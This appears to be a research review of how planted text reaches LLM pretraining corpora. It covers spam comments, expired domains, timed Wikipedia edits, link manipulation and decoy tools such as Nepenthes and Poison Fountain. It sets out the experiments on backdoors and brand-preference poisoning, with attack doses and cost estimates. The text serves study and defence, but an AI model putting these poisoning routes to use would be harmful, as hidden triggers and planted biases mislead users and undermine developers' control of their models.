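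Getting the comments published may be the harder part, and HALFLIFE does not measure it. The paper's appendix lists 372,883 pages with comments, of which only 84,429 (23 percent) accepted comments without an account. These pages must come from a different sample, because they outnumber the pages in the main one. If the 23 percent applied to the main sample and the spammer could comment only on those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to 0.03 percent and the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000.

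A form that needs no account may still reject automated posts or hold them for a moderator. Graf and colleagues confirmed that automated comments could appear on WordPress, but only on their own test sites, which they had set up to allow anonymous comments. Years earlier, researchers at Curtin University ran a live test that is a better guide to what real sites accept. About 12 percent of the blogs and forums they targeted displayed a spam link. At that rate, getting 6,300 comments published would take a little over 50,000 posts, though spam defences may have changed since the Curtin test.

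The HALFLIFE estimate also leaves out the chance that the crawler visits a page after the comment appears, because every page in the sample was already in Common Crawl. *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2025) reports a crawl of 2.29 billion pages, of which 636 million had new addresses. The other 1.65 billion were repeat visits, which could have picked up new comments. But Baack reports that Common Crawl's database held about 25 billion known addresses in August 2023. If it is still that large, a single crawl covers less than a tenth of it. A comment that a moderator deletes within a week may therefore never be crawled, while one that stays up for years has many chances to enter a corpus.

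HALFLIFE also tests only one extractor and one set of filters. Very different pages can survive filtering depending on the extractor, so another pipeline could let through far more comments or far fewer. Commercial developers may use their own crawlers and filters, which outsiders cannot test in this way.

These uncertainties matter less for a backdoor, which needs few copies, than for an attack that depends on the planted text's share of the corpus. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067 percent of documents), but the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second a share of the finished corpus. A spammer might manage 50,000 posts, but reaching 0.13 percent would mean planting text on every page with comments, about 78 million of them in a crawl the size of November 2025's.

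### Why advertisements do not get through

Anyone can put text on other people's pages by buying advertising space through an automated exchange, and the page owner does not have to approve each advertisement. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Almost 93 percent of the slots were empty, because Common Crawl does not run the scripts that fill them.

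Even a crawler that ran scripts would miss the advertisers' text. Graf and colleagues reopened 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser that ran them, and about three quarters of the ad slots filled with iframes, which are separate web pages displayed inside the main one. Browsers isolate an iframe that comes from another site, so its text does not become part of the main page's text. Another 5.6 percent of the slots put text on the main page, but it was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code.

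Advertising networks did not design this isolation to protect training corpora, and it applies only to automated advertisements. A sponsored article is part of the page's own text, so it could pass through extraction like any other article. Extraction would also remove any `sponsored` label from its links. Graf and colleagues left such articles out because each one needs the publisher's agreement, which makes them hard to place in large numbers.

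### What rewriting removes

Some corpus makers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text by having OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. For each of four kinds of attack, they tested about 300 pages that had already passed the filters. Three of the attacks used a trigger phrase meant to set off the planted behaviour.

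| Planted text | What they checked for | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by gibberish | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeated instruction | The repetition | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removes strange wording but keeps most of the meaning, so it is effective against backdoors that need an exact phrase. If a corpus maker kept only the rewritten pages, getting 250 intact copies of the gibberish attack into the corpus would take about 16 million attempts instead of 190,000. A spammer who praises a loan company would need only about one and a half times as many attempts. These results come from one model and one instruction, and a different instruction might remove more of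 the claims.

### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied two cheaper attacks available to an adversary who knows in advance which pages a dataset will include.

One route was to buy expired domains listed in image datasets such as LAION-400M. The buyer can then replace the images that later users download, but not the captions. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or at least 0.01 percent of COYO-700M, a set of about 747 million images. For $1,000, an adversary could control at least 0.05 percent of LAION-400M and 0.10 percent of COYO-700M. About 0.1 percent of COYO-700M was already for sale at that price on the day it came out, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some domains had expired by then.

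The attack works only if people are still downloading the images. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but returned errors instead of images. They also used robots.txt to turn away ordinary crawlers, and noted that the programs people use to download these datasets ignore it. Even if those programs obeyed it, an attacker could still let them in, because whoever buys a domain also controls its robots.txt file.

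Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack on two of the datasets and found none. After they warned dataset maintainers, six datasets added cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download program.

Checking images against their original hashes can discard a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode images for harmless reasons, and the check rejects those images too. LAION-400M's makers left the check optional, and three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

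The other route was to edit Wikipedia just before someone copied it. Wikipedia offers regular snapshots for people who want its text and forbids crawling the live site. An edit present when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot, even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. The program worked through the articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an adversary could time an edit to within an hour, on average. About 32 percent of the edits that editors reversed had lasted more than an hour.

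From these figures, they calculated that an adversary could get planted text into 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles, though they made no edits themselves. They called the estimate conservative but acknowledged that Wikipedia's editing limits and account blocks would probably keep the real figure lower. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one, with a worst case of 25.3 percent.

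At a 6.5 percent success rate, getting 250 copies into a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits. A single edit takes almost no effort, but thousands of bad edits timed around one snapshot would be hard to hide from Wikipedia's volunteers. This makes Wikipedia better suited to an adversary who wants to change a few particular articles than to one who needs many copies.

Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, who acknowledged it. Carlini's team suggested copying the articles in random order, or waiting before releasing a snapshot so that it could include later corrections. On English Wikipedia, editors had reversed about half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so waiting a day would cut the number of bad edits left in a snapshot by a factor of five. The paper does not report that Wikimedia adopted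 either suggestion.

### How links affect what Common Crawl collects

A model trained on plain text never receives the links, but they can still affect which pages are in its training corpus. Between 2013 and 2016, Common Crawl found new pages mainly through lists of addresses donated by other organisations, such as the search company blekko. Baack explains that these donations dwindled, and that simply following links from crawled pages would have brought in a lot of link spam. In 2017 Common Crawl began making its own maps of the links between websites. *Common Crawl's First In-House Web Graph* (Nagel, 2017) presents the first map, which was used to rank sites for expanding the crawl.

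Besides a domain's harmonic centrality, the crawler considers when it last fetched each page, partly to favour those it has not fetched recently. Links also help the crawler discover pages. For some crawls in 2018 and 2019, Common Crawl looked for new addresses within six links of the home pages of the 50 million highest-ranked sites.

A rough calculation shows why harmonic centrality is hard to manipulate with large numbers of worthless links. Suppose 30 million domains can reach the loan company's website, each through a path of four links. Each domain adds a quarter of a point, so the site scores 7.5 million. If a spammer registers 1,000 new domains and links them directly to the site, the score rises by 1,000 points, or about 0.01 percent. Under PageRank with its usual settings, 1,000 such links could give an otherwise unlinked site more than 100 times the average score. But a single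 link from a very well-connected website might shorten all 30 million paths to three links, adding 2.5 million points to the loan site's harmonic centrality. Spammers therefore have a reason to seek a few well-placed links when this measure is used.

Links in blog comments might not help spammers raise a domain's score. Most of these links are marked nofollow, which Common Crawl says its crawler honours. If its link maps also leave out nofollow links, those links have no effect on the score, but Common Crawl's announcements of the maps don't mention nofollow. Links from a spammer's own sites or from hacked pages need not carry the attribute.

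The best evidence that link spam has entered the crawl comes from Nagel (2017), in *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017*. The map for those months contained 5.1 billion hosts, which are individual site names such as blog.example.com. Nagel estimated that half or more might belong to link spam, and identified 300,000 spam domains that accounted for 2.25 billion of the hosts. *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls* describes spam sites that use scripts to generate huge numbers of pages and hostnames, partly to influence search rankings.

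The spam domains accounted for 44 percent of the hosts on the map but only 1.6 percent of the pages in the October 2017 crawl, or 56 million of 3.6 billion. Common Crawl's selection method may partly explain the difference, though many of the hosts may have had few pages worth fetching. Even if only one in 1,000 of the spam pages had passed a corpus maker's filters, 56,000 would have reached the corpus. The 56 million excludes pages from any spam domains that Nagel did not recognise. Common Crawl said it would start penalising pages from the domains it had found.

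The following year, Nagel (2018) reported in *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Feb/Mar/Apr 2018* that some sites were using robots.txt for link spam. The file can list sitemaps, which tell crawlers where to find a site's pages, and some sites listed sitemaps on other sites. Common Crawl added 2.5 million of these links to its map to make link spam easier to detect.

In 2017 the spammers were probably targeting search engines, and Common Crawl collected some of the same pages, so none of this shows that they were trying to influence training data. More recently, according to Common Crawl (2026), search marketers have used its rankings to compare domains and choose where to seek links, hoping that language models will mention their clients more often. Common Crawl encourages this, and suggests that one link from a central site could do more than dozens from isolated ones.

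These marketers can see how their domains rank because Common Crawl publishes the scores in *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026), which covers 118 million domains. This gives link builders feedback long before anyone trains a model on the pages. However, a higher score means only that a domain is more likely to be crawled. The domains that chatbots cite most often also tend to rank highly, but Common Crawl thinks genuine authority is probably the main reason.

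Expired domains could make it easier to get planted text into a corpus, because a buyer may inherit the links that point to the old site. In *Page Rank in 2025*, Bertasi (2025) told Common Crawl's mailing list about a project to find expired domains worth buying, but didn't say what they would be for. Nagel replied that it is hard to separate good sites from spam by following links from a list of trusted sites, because large, reputable sites sometimes link to spam, and spam sites disappear so quickly that a list that worked one month fails the next.

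## Training experiments: how much planted text changes a model

The estimate that a backdoor takes about 190,000 attempts rests on experiments in which 250 planted documents taught a model a hidden response to a rare phrase. Most commercial spammers, however, want to influence a model's answers to ordinary questions that contain no such phrase. A spammer working for a loan company, for example, wants the model to favour that company whenever anyone asks about loans. How much planted text this takes depends on whether the amount has to grow with the corpus. In the experiments so far, later training has often removed most of the effect.

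### A hidden response from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. The standard corpus had about 20 tokens per parameter, though some smaller models got half or twice that many. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus to teach the model to produce gibberish after a rare phrase.

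They then had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 13-billion-parameter model's training corpus had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model's standard corpus. The 250 planted documents made up 0.00016 percent of the larger corpus and 0.0035 percent of the smaller one, yet they worked about equally well in both. One possible reason is that the phrase appears nowhere else, so extra clean text doesn't contradict what the model has learned about it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the planted documents' smaller share of the corpus.

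Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a phrase. To save money, they resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the planted share of the new text from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had been trained on.

The planted documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a 37-word comment has about 50. If the attack only requires the phrase to appear 250 times, 250 comments might be enough. If it requires the same 420,000 tokens of planted text, a spammer would have to get 8,400 comments into the corpus, which would take about 6.5 million attempts at the 0.13 percent inclusion probability for comments. Souly and colleagues did not test texts as short as comments, so either 250 or 8,400 comments could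 be the right figure.

### What later training removes

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it further on examples of good answers (instruction tuning), and often on comparisons between better and worse answers. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether planted behaviour survives both stages. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were planted.

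Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after later training. One made the model produce gibberish, one made it repeat the private text in its prompt, and one made it favor certain products or false claims. The fourth was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Later training overcame it, although the trigger phrase still often made the answers incoherent.

The gibberish attack persisted when planted text made up 0.001 percent of training tokens, or about a million tokens. This is compatible with the idea that an attack needs a constant amount of planted text rather than a constant share. Every model in the experiment read the same amount of text, so a fixed share was also a fixed amount, and the results cannot show which one matters.

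Souly and colleagues found that later training almost eliminated language switching in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. However, that training used 2,000 examples of English answers to German questions, which directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an adversary has planted can't choose examples so precisely.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour, in which a trigger makes an AI agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained each in three further stages on clean data. At all three sizes, 250 planted documents had no effect on the finished model. With 2,500 documents, a 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4 percent of prompts. When planted text made up 0.1 percent of the corpus, the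 figure was 20 percent.

The low-dose results come from single training runs and are erratic. Planting 50,000 documents worked on 21 percent of prompts in a 1.7-billion-parameter model but on 0.8 percent in the 4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more clean text. Even when planted text made up 0.1 percent of tokens, the success rate ranged from 4 to 20 percent across three runs of the larger model.

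The documents were also short, at about 200 tokens each, judging from the doses that Hu and colleagues report. So 250 of them contained an eighth as much planted text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. The failure at 250 could be due to the shorter documents, the harder behaviour or the later training. The 250-document result is therefore best supported for a simple behaviour, taught by long documents, in a model with no later training.

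A hidden response is useful only to someone who can get the phrase into a model's input. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers might want to put the phrase on their own pages, so that a chatbot that retrieved them would produce gibberish instead of reusing the text.

### Shifting a preference between brands

To shift a model's preference, planted text has to influence answers to ordinary questions and compete with everything else in the corpus about the same brands. Graf and colleagues measured this with three pairs of competitors: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one company for reasons such as safety or cost. They used 40 of these as planted text and kept the other 20 for testing.

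The researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with one planted preference per model. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score around 50 percent. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added compared with a clean model of the same size.

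| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% planted | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% planted | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
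| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

In the largest model, planted text raised the preference for the promoted brand by 11 to 19 points before instruction tuning, but by only 2 to 3 points afterwards. Using a hundred times as much planted text made almost no difference to the effect that remained after tuning. Each pair of brands was tested with 20 questions, so some of these small differences could be due to chance.

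The planted texts in the table imitated a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format that a corpus maker could easily filter out. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels and left only a question and an answer, the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 18.2 points before tuning and ended 0.3 points below the clean model after tuning. A comment that just praises a lender is more like this unlabelled text, so the results for conversations may overstate what spammers can achieve.

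Zhang and colleagues had more success with larger models. They used 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs for factual comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller. Their models of up to 7 billion parameters still leaned towards the promoted answers after later training. They tested this attack only at 0.1 percent of tokens. If they divided the planted text evenly among the 100 pairs, each pair got about 0.001 percent, so the share for a single brand may have been as low as the lowest in the table.

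The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why their results disagree. The planted conversations in the earlier experiment were more varied and used the formats of five existing chatbots. The two experiments also used different data for later training. Until someone tests these differences separately, there is no good basis for predicting how much of a preference would survive in a commercial model, which usually goes through much more later training than either set of models did.

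*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 percent of a model's training data with medical misinformation, and harmful completions rose by 4.8 percent. The model's scores on standard tests did not change, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the increase.

These measurements also don't show whether a change in a model's outputs affects a company's sales. A model can give a slightly higher probability to a sentence praising Citroën and still recommend Renault, or describe both evenly, when a customer asks for advice. This possibility lowers q, the chance that the changed behaviour reaches users, in the inequality for when planting text pays.

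### Whether the dose grows with the corpus

A dose of 0.001 percent sounds small, but a large corpus makes it a lot of text. In a corpus of 6 trillion tokens it comes to 60 million planted tokens, or 1.2 million comments of 50 tokens each. At an inclusion probability of 0.13 percent, a spammer would need

1,200,000 / 0.0013 ≈ 920 million

attempts, which would cost $9.2 million at one cent each. Even a spammer who posted only on pages with comment sections would have to publish 30 million comments, because only about 4 percent of them would reach the corpus. That is enough to put one on nearly two fifths of the pages with comments in Common Crawl's November 2025 crawl. So much similar text would be hard to hide from blog owners and corpus makers.

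This calculation assumes that a corpus ten times larger requires ten times as much planted text for the same effect. The results for brand preference before tuning don't fit that assumption well. If only the planted text's share of the corpus mattered, a share of 0.001 percent should have had about the same effect at every model size, but the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest.

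The number of planted tokens predicts the results better than their share of the corpus does. In the 65-million-parameter model, about 260,000 planted tokens, or 0.01 percent of the corpus, raised the preference by 9.5 points. In the 709-million-parameter model, about 280,000 tokens made up only 0.001 percent of the corpus but raised the preference by 11.1 points. With ten times as many planted tokens, the two models shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The models with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters matched less closely, shifting by 16.0 and 11.2 points with roughly half a million planted tokens each.

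These comparisons are harder to interpret because the larger corpora were always used to train larger models. More clean text may dilute planted text, while larger models offset the dilution by learning more from each example. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this explanation from experiments on how models learn facts.

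Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies with web text and found that a model learned almost nothing from the biographies until their share of the training text passed a threshold. When biographies made up 20 percent of the text, a 70-million-parameter model memorized almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Above 30 percent, its accuracy began to climb. Gu and colleagues explain that a small model has limited capacity, and using it for common patterns in web text reduces errors more than memorizing biographies does. Longer training does not help much, because each repetition of a biography comes with more web text.

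The threshold falls as models grow. In one set of experiments, the share of training text that a fact needed was roughly proportional to 1/M^1.15, where M is the number of parameters. Multiplying this share by the size of the corpus, D, shows how the required amount of text changes:

amount needed ∝ D / M^1.15

The amount of planted text needed to change a model falls by about 30 percent if a developer makes both the model and the corpus ten times larger, but rises tenfold if the developer trains the same model on ten times as much text. It is therefore better to assume that the amount grows in proportion to the corpus when a small model is trained on a huge corpus, and that it stays constant when the model grows along with its corpus.

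However, the invented people in these biographies appeared nowhere else in the training text, whereas praise for Citroën has to compete with praise for Renault, and a larger corpus usually contains more of both. *Layer of Truth* (2025) trained existing models further on text with planted facts that contradicted what they had already learned. The models gave false answers more often as the false share of the new text grew, but the rate passed 55 percent only when at least 90 percent of that text was false. No spammer could reach such a share of a whole corpus, although one might reach it for a subject that hardly anyone else writes about.

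For an adversary who simply wants to make a model worse, the available evidence concerns shares. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with clean ones and measured how much worse they predicted ordinary text. The loss of quality grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share:

loss of quality ≈ C × (corrupted share)^a

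Both C and a changed with model size and training length. If a were 1, cutting the corrupted share to a tenth would cut the damage to a tenth. A fixed amount of meaningless text would then do less and less harm as clean text was added to the corpus.

### What the dose means for a spammer

The cost of an attack varies greatly with these assumptions. The table uses the same comment length, inclusion probability and price of one cent per attempt for every case. The third row uses the 520,000 planted tokens that shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 11 points before tuning.

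| Aim | Dose | Comments in the corpus | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden response | 250 documents of any length | 250 | 190,000 | $1,900 |
| Hidden response | 420,000 tokens | 8,400 | 6.5 million | $65,000 |
| Shift in preference | 520,000 tokens, whatever the size of the corpus | 10,400 | 8 million | $80,000 |
| Shift in preference | 0.001% of 6 trillion tokens | 1.2 million | 920 million | $9.2 million |

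The two middle rows are close together, so a shift in preference may not need many more planted tokens than a hidden response does. Most of the gap between $1,900 and $9.2 million comes from different ways of counting the dose and scaling it up. The effects differ more clearly. In the gibberish experiment, 250 documents reliably changed what the model wrote after the phrase, while 520,000 tokens of praise left a shift of 2.3 points after tuning.

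The third row also requires a long extrapolation. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, and a corpus of 6 trillion is more than 100 times larger. Even the largest model in these from-scratch experiments, the 13-billion-parameter model in the gibberish experiment, was trained on only 260 billion tokens.

A loan company that pays for planted comments would therefore spend between tens of thousands and millions of dollars on a result that later training may nearly erase. If the model's recommendation earned it only a few thousand dollars, the attack would lose money even at the lower estimate. A spammer who already posts millions of comments for clicks avoids nearly all of this cost.

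The experiments on brands may also underestimate what planted text can do for a little-known company. Citroën and Boeing appear on many web pages, but a new lender may appear on only a few dozen, so planted comments could supply most of what a model learns about it. Graf and colleagues raise a similar concern about languages with little text online, where the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the text. A fair test would plant praise for brands ranging from famous to unknown and compare how much of the effect remains after tuning.

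## Case reports: publishers who serve decoy text to crawlers

Since January 2025, several site owners have served decoy pages to AI crawlers and explained why, and some have released tools that let others do the same. Their accounts are good evidence that site owners have a motive to do this and that the methods can feed text to a crawler, but weak evidence of scale, because people who set traps often keep quiet about them. None of the accounts includes a test on a trained model.

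### Garbled copies behind nofollow links

The clearest case of a publisher reacting to ignored signals is Heydon Pickering, who writes about web development. In *Poisoning Well*, a post on HeydonWorks, he objects to AI companies training on writing they have no right to use. He considers robots.txt futile because he expects crawlers to ignore it and because new AI companies appear too quickly for anyone to keep the list up to date. Taking his articles off the open web would also shut out human readers, so he left them up and added garbled copies for the crawlers.

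The copies could hurt Pickering's search ranking if Google indexed them. A site owner can recognise Google's crawler by checking its network address, but Pickering found this too technical, and other crawlers pretend to be Google's. Instead, he gave each article a nofollow link to its garbled copy. He assumed that Google would not follow the link, since a search engine gains nothing from text that its author disowns. He also assumed that AI crawlers would follow it, since their operators take whatever they can reach. He called this "a leap of faith".

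A program makes the copies by replacing words with random ones from a fixed list. In HeydonWorks' garbled version of the post itself, "the open web" becomes "the happy square".

Neither assumption is safe. Google treats nofollow only as a hint when it decides what to crawl, so Pickering added a noindex instruction to the copies and a robots.txt rule that blocks Google's crawler from them. But the rule also stops the crawler from reading the noindex instruction, so a copy could still appear in search results.

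Common Crawl says it honours nofollow, so the decoy copies should not reach its archive. A crawler that follows the link may still be obeying robots.txt, because Pickering's rule against fetching the copies applies only to Google's crawler. To catch only crawlers that ignore robots.txt, a publisher would have to disallow the decoys for all crawlers, as the screening argument requires. A crawler that takes the decoy can also collect the original article.

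Pickering doubts that the method works. He admits that he isn't an AI specialist, doesn't know what kind of text would do the most damage, and expects to achieve little unless many other writers join in. A rough calculation supports his doubt. If all 100 garbled articles on a site, at 1,500 tokens each, entered a corpus of 6 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0000025 percent of it, and reaching 0.001 percent would take 400 such sites. The copies also share no trigger phrase or claim that a model could learn from repetition. Pickering planned to watch only whether a popular article of his lost its place in Google's rankings, which would measure the harm to him rather than to any model.

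### Mazes of generated pages

In January 2025, a developer using the pseudonym Aaron released Nepenthes, a tarpit, or trap that wastes crawlers' time. It serves them slow-loading pages whose links lead only to more generated pages. The pages can include text from a Markov generator, which chooses each word according to which words followed the previous ones in a sample text. Short phrases sound normal, but the text as a whole makes no sense.

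Aaron was partly complaining that crawlers ignored publishers' signals. According to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* (2025), he began planning the tool after Facebook's crawler had hit his site more than 30 million times, and he hoped to give "teeth" to robots.txt. In 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, he also described the release as a work of art and an expression of rage at how the internet was changing. On his website, he suggests using the tool defensively, to hide real pages among fake ones, or offensively, to waste AI companies' resources.

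Nobody knows how many sites run Nepenthes, partly because its users are discouraged from announcing it. Aaron told Ars Technica that "a handful" of owners had contacted him and that he could see others using it from his server logs. He said Nepenthes could trap every major crawler except OpenAI's. Google's was among those caught, so publishers who run Nepenthes may also be trapping a crawler they want.

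Another developer, Gergely Nagy, soon built a similar tool called Iocaine. AI crawlers had been using nearly all his server's bandwidth, and he told Ars Technica that Iocaine immediately cut bot traffic by about 94 percent. Because that benefit does not depend on harming a model, publishers would have a reason to keep their traps even if every corpus maker filtered out the decoy text.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how Iocaine traps a crawler by running one through an ordinary site and a local copy of Iocaine, with similar page sizes and the same number of links per page. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, it reached the researchers' limit of 1,500 requests with 5,053 addresses still to visit.

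*Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website with a practically unlimited number of pages about an invented company. Silvers published a robots.txt file, did not slow or block any AI crawler, and served a billion requests in five months. Alibaba's crawler made 248 million of them, OpenAI's GPTBot 151 million and Anthropic's ClaudeBot 63 million. GPTBot evidently did not avoid this site, although OpenAI's crawler had escaped Nepenthes.

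These requests do not show that the crawlers broke any rule or that a developer trained on the pages. GPTBot requested robots.txt only five times, so a publisher who sets a trap behind a new rule could catch a crawler that obeys robots.txt but has not yet read the new version. The traffic also overwhelmed Silvers's server at one point, and the project relied on donated computing and bandwidth. Nepenthes limits this load by responding slowly.

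### Irrelevant pages from Cloudflare

Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (March 2025) introduced a milder kind of maze as an optional feature for websites that use its network. When Cloudflare suspects a visitor of crawling against the site owner's wishes, it adds hidden links that lead to AI-generated pages. Cloudflare had found that scrapers change tactics once they know they are blocked, so the feature wastes their time without alerting them. It also helps identify bots, since a person is unlikely to follow four links into the maze.

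The pages in Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth contain real scientific facts unrelated to the website, because Cloudflare did not want to spread misinformation. A corpus that included them would gain accurate but machine-written text. Cloudflare hoped to leave scrapers with less useful training data, so AI Labyrinth is more a way to deny crawlers good text than a form of data poisoning.

Cloudflare shows the links only to suspected scrapers, not to verified crawlers. It can look for patterns across many sites, which gives it more evidence than a single site owner has. Marcus Butler, who wrote a decoy tool called Quixotic, explained in a comment on Schneier (2025), *AI Data Poisoning*, that scrapers imitate ordinary browsers and switch between network addresses. Alibaba's crawler made the most requests in Silvers's experiment and identified itself as the Chrome browser, so a trap that looked only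 for known crawler names would have missed it.

The feature is free, but when Cloudflare announced it, the company did not estimate how many sites would use it or report any effect on a model. Zhang and colleagues note that more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. Many owners will evidently act against crawlers when it takes little effort, though those who block a crawler do not necessarily want to mislead it.

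### Faulty code from Poison Fountain

The organisers of Poison Fountain, which drew press attention in January 2026, want to damage AI models whether or not crawlers obey publishers. In their statement, they call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source told The Register that the members worked for major American AI companies (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The source argued that nobody could stop the technology now that it had spread, so weapons were the only option left.

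Participating websites pass crawlers' requests to a central service, which generates a new document each time. Many of these documents contain computer code with deliberate mistakes. One sample, quoted in the Hacker News discussion *Poison Fountain*, posted by atomic128, gave the Earth's average radius as 7,381 kilometres, when it is about 6,371. The code also subtracted a satellite's altitude from the radius instead of adding it. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 documents by hand and found at least one error in 68 percent of them.

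The number of participating sites is unknown. On the project's Reddit forum, the developer wrote 54 percent of the posts whose author Zhang and colleagues could identify. The developer also announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Each took effect without site owners having to do anything, so one person can change what every participating site serves.

### What reached Common Crawl and FineWeb

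Zhang and colleagues looked for decoys in Common Crawl by starting with eight web addresses where people on Reddit had said they served generated text. Three of them had decoys in the crawls from January to June 2026:

| Source | Times archived | Different documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes's own maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made maze | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain's own feed | 14 | 14 |

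Two other websites run by Iocaine's developer supplied another 4,353 documents. In every case, the tool's makers ran the site. The only independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in the archive. The counts are therefore a poor guide to wider adoption, especially because the search could not find sites whose owners kept their decoys secret.

These decoys reached Common Crawl's crawler, which obeys robots.txt. The robots.txt file on Nepenthes's public site disallows only the download folders, so crawlers that obey it can still enter the maze. Poison Fountain's feed returns generated text even when a crawler requests robots.txt, so the crawler gets no instruction to stay out.

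At least one decoy page entered a published training corpus. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb drawn from two 2025 crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page. Those crawls had archived 36 pages from the maze. In the researchers' reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3 percent of archived maze pages survived, so about one of the 36 would be expected to get through.

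One page of nonsense among 443 million is very unlikely to change a model, though Zhang and colleagues did not train one to test this. Poison Fountain's 14 archived documents are also far fewer than the 250 that created a backdoor in earlier experiments. Even 250 Poison Fountain documents might not have a comparable effect, because each contains different mistakes.

### How easily a corpus maker can remove decoys

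Many critics expect corpus makers to filter decoys out. Jürgen Geuter, a computer scientist who helped publicise Nepenthes, told Ars Technica that AI companies could probably detect gibberish and drop it. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter suggested that AI companies would use Poison Fountain as free practice material for their filters. Zhang and colleagues found that Reddit users were divided. Of 43 discussions with testable claims about decoys, there were 11 in which users said the text would pass filters and 16 in which they expected filters to remove it.

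Zhang and colleagues ran decoys and ordinary pages through reconstructions of three corpus makers' filters. The table shows how many survived.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Poison Fountain's prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

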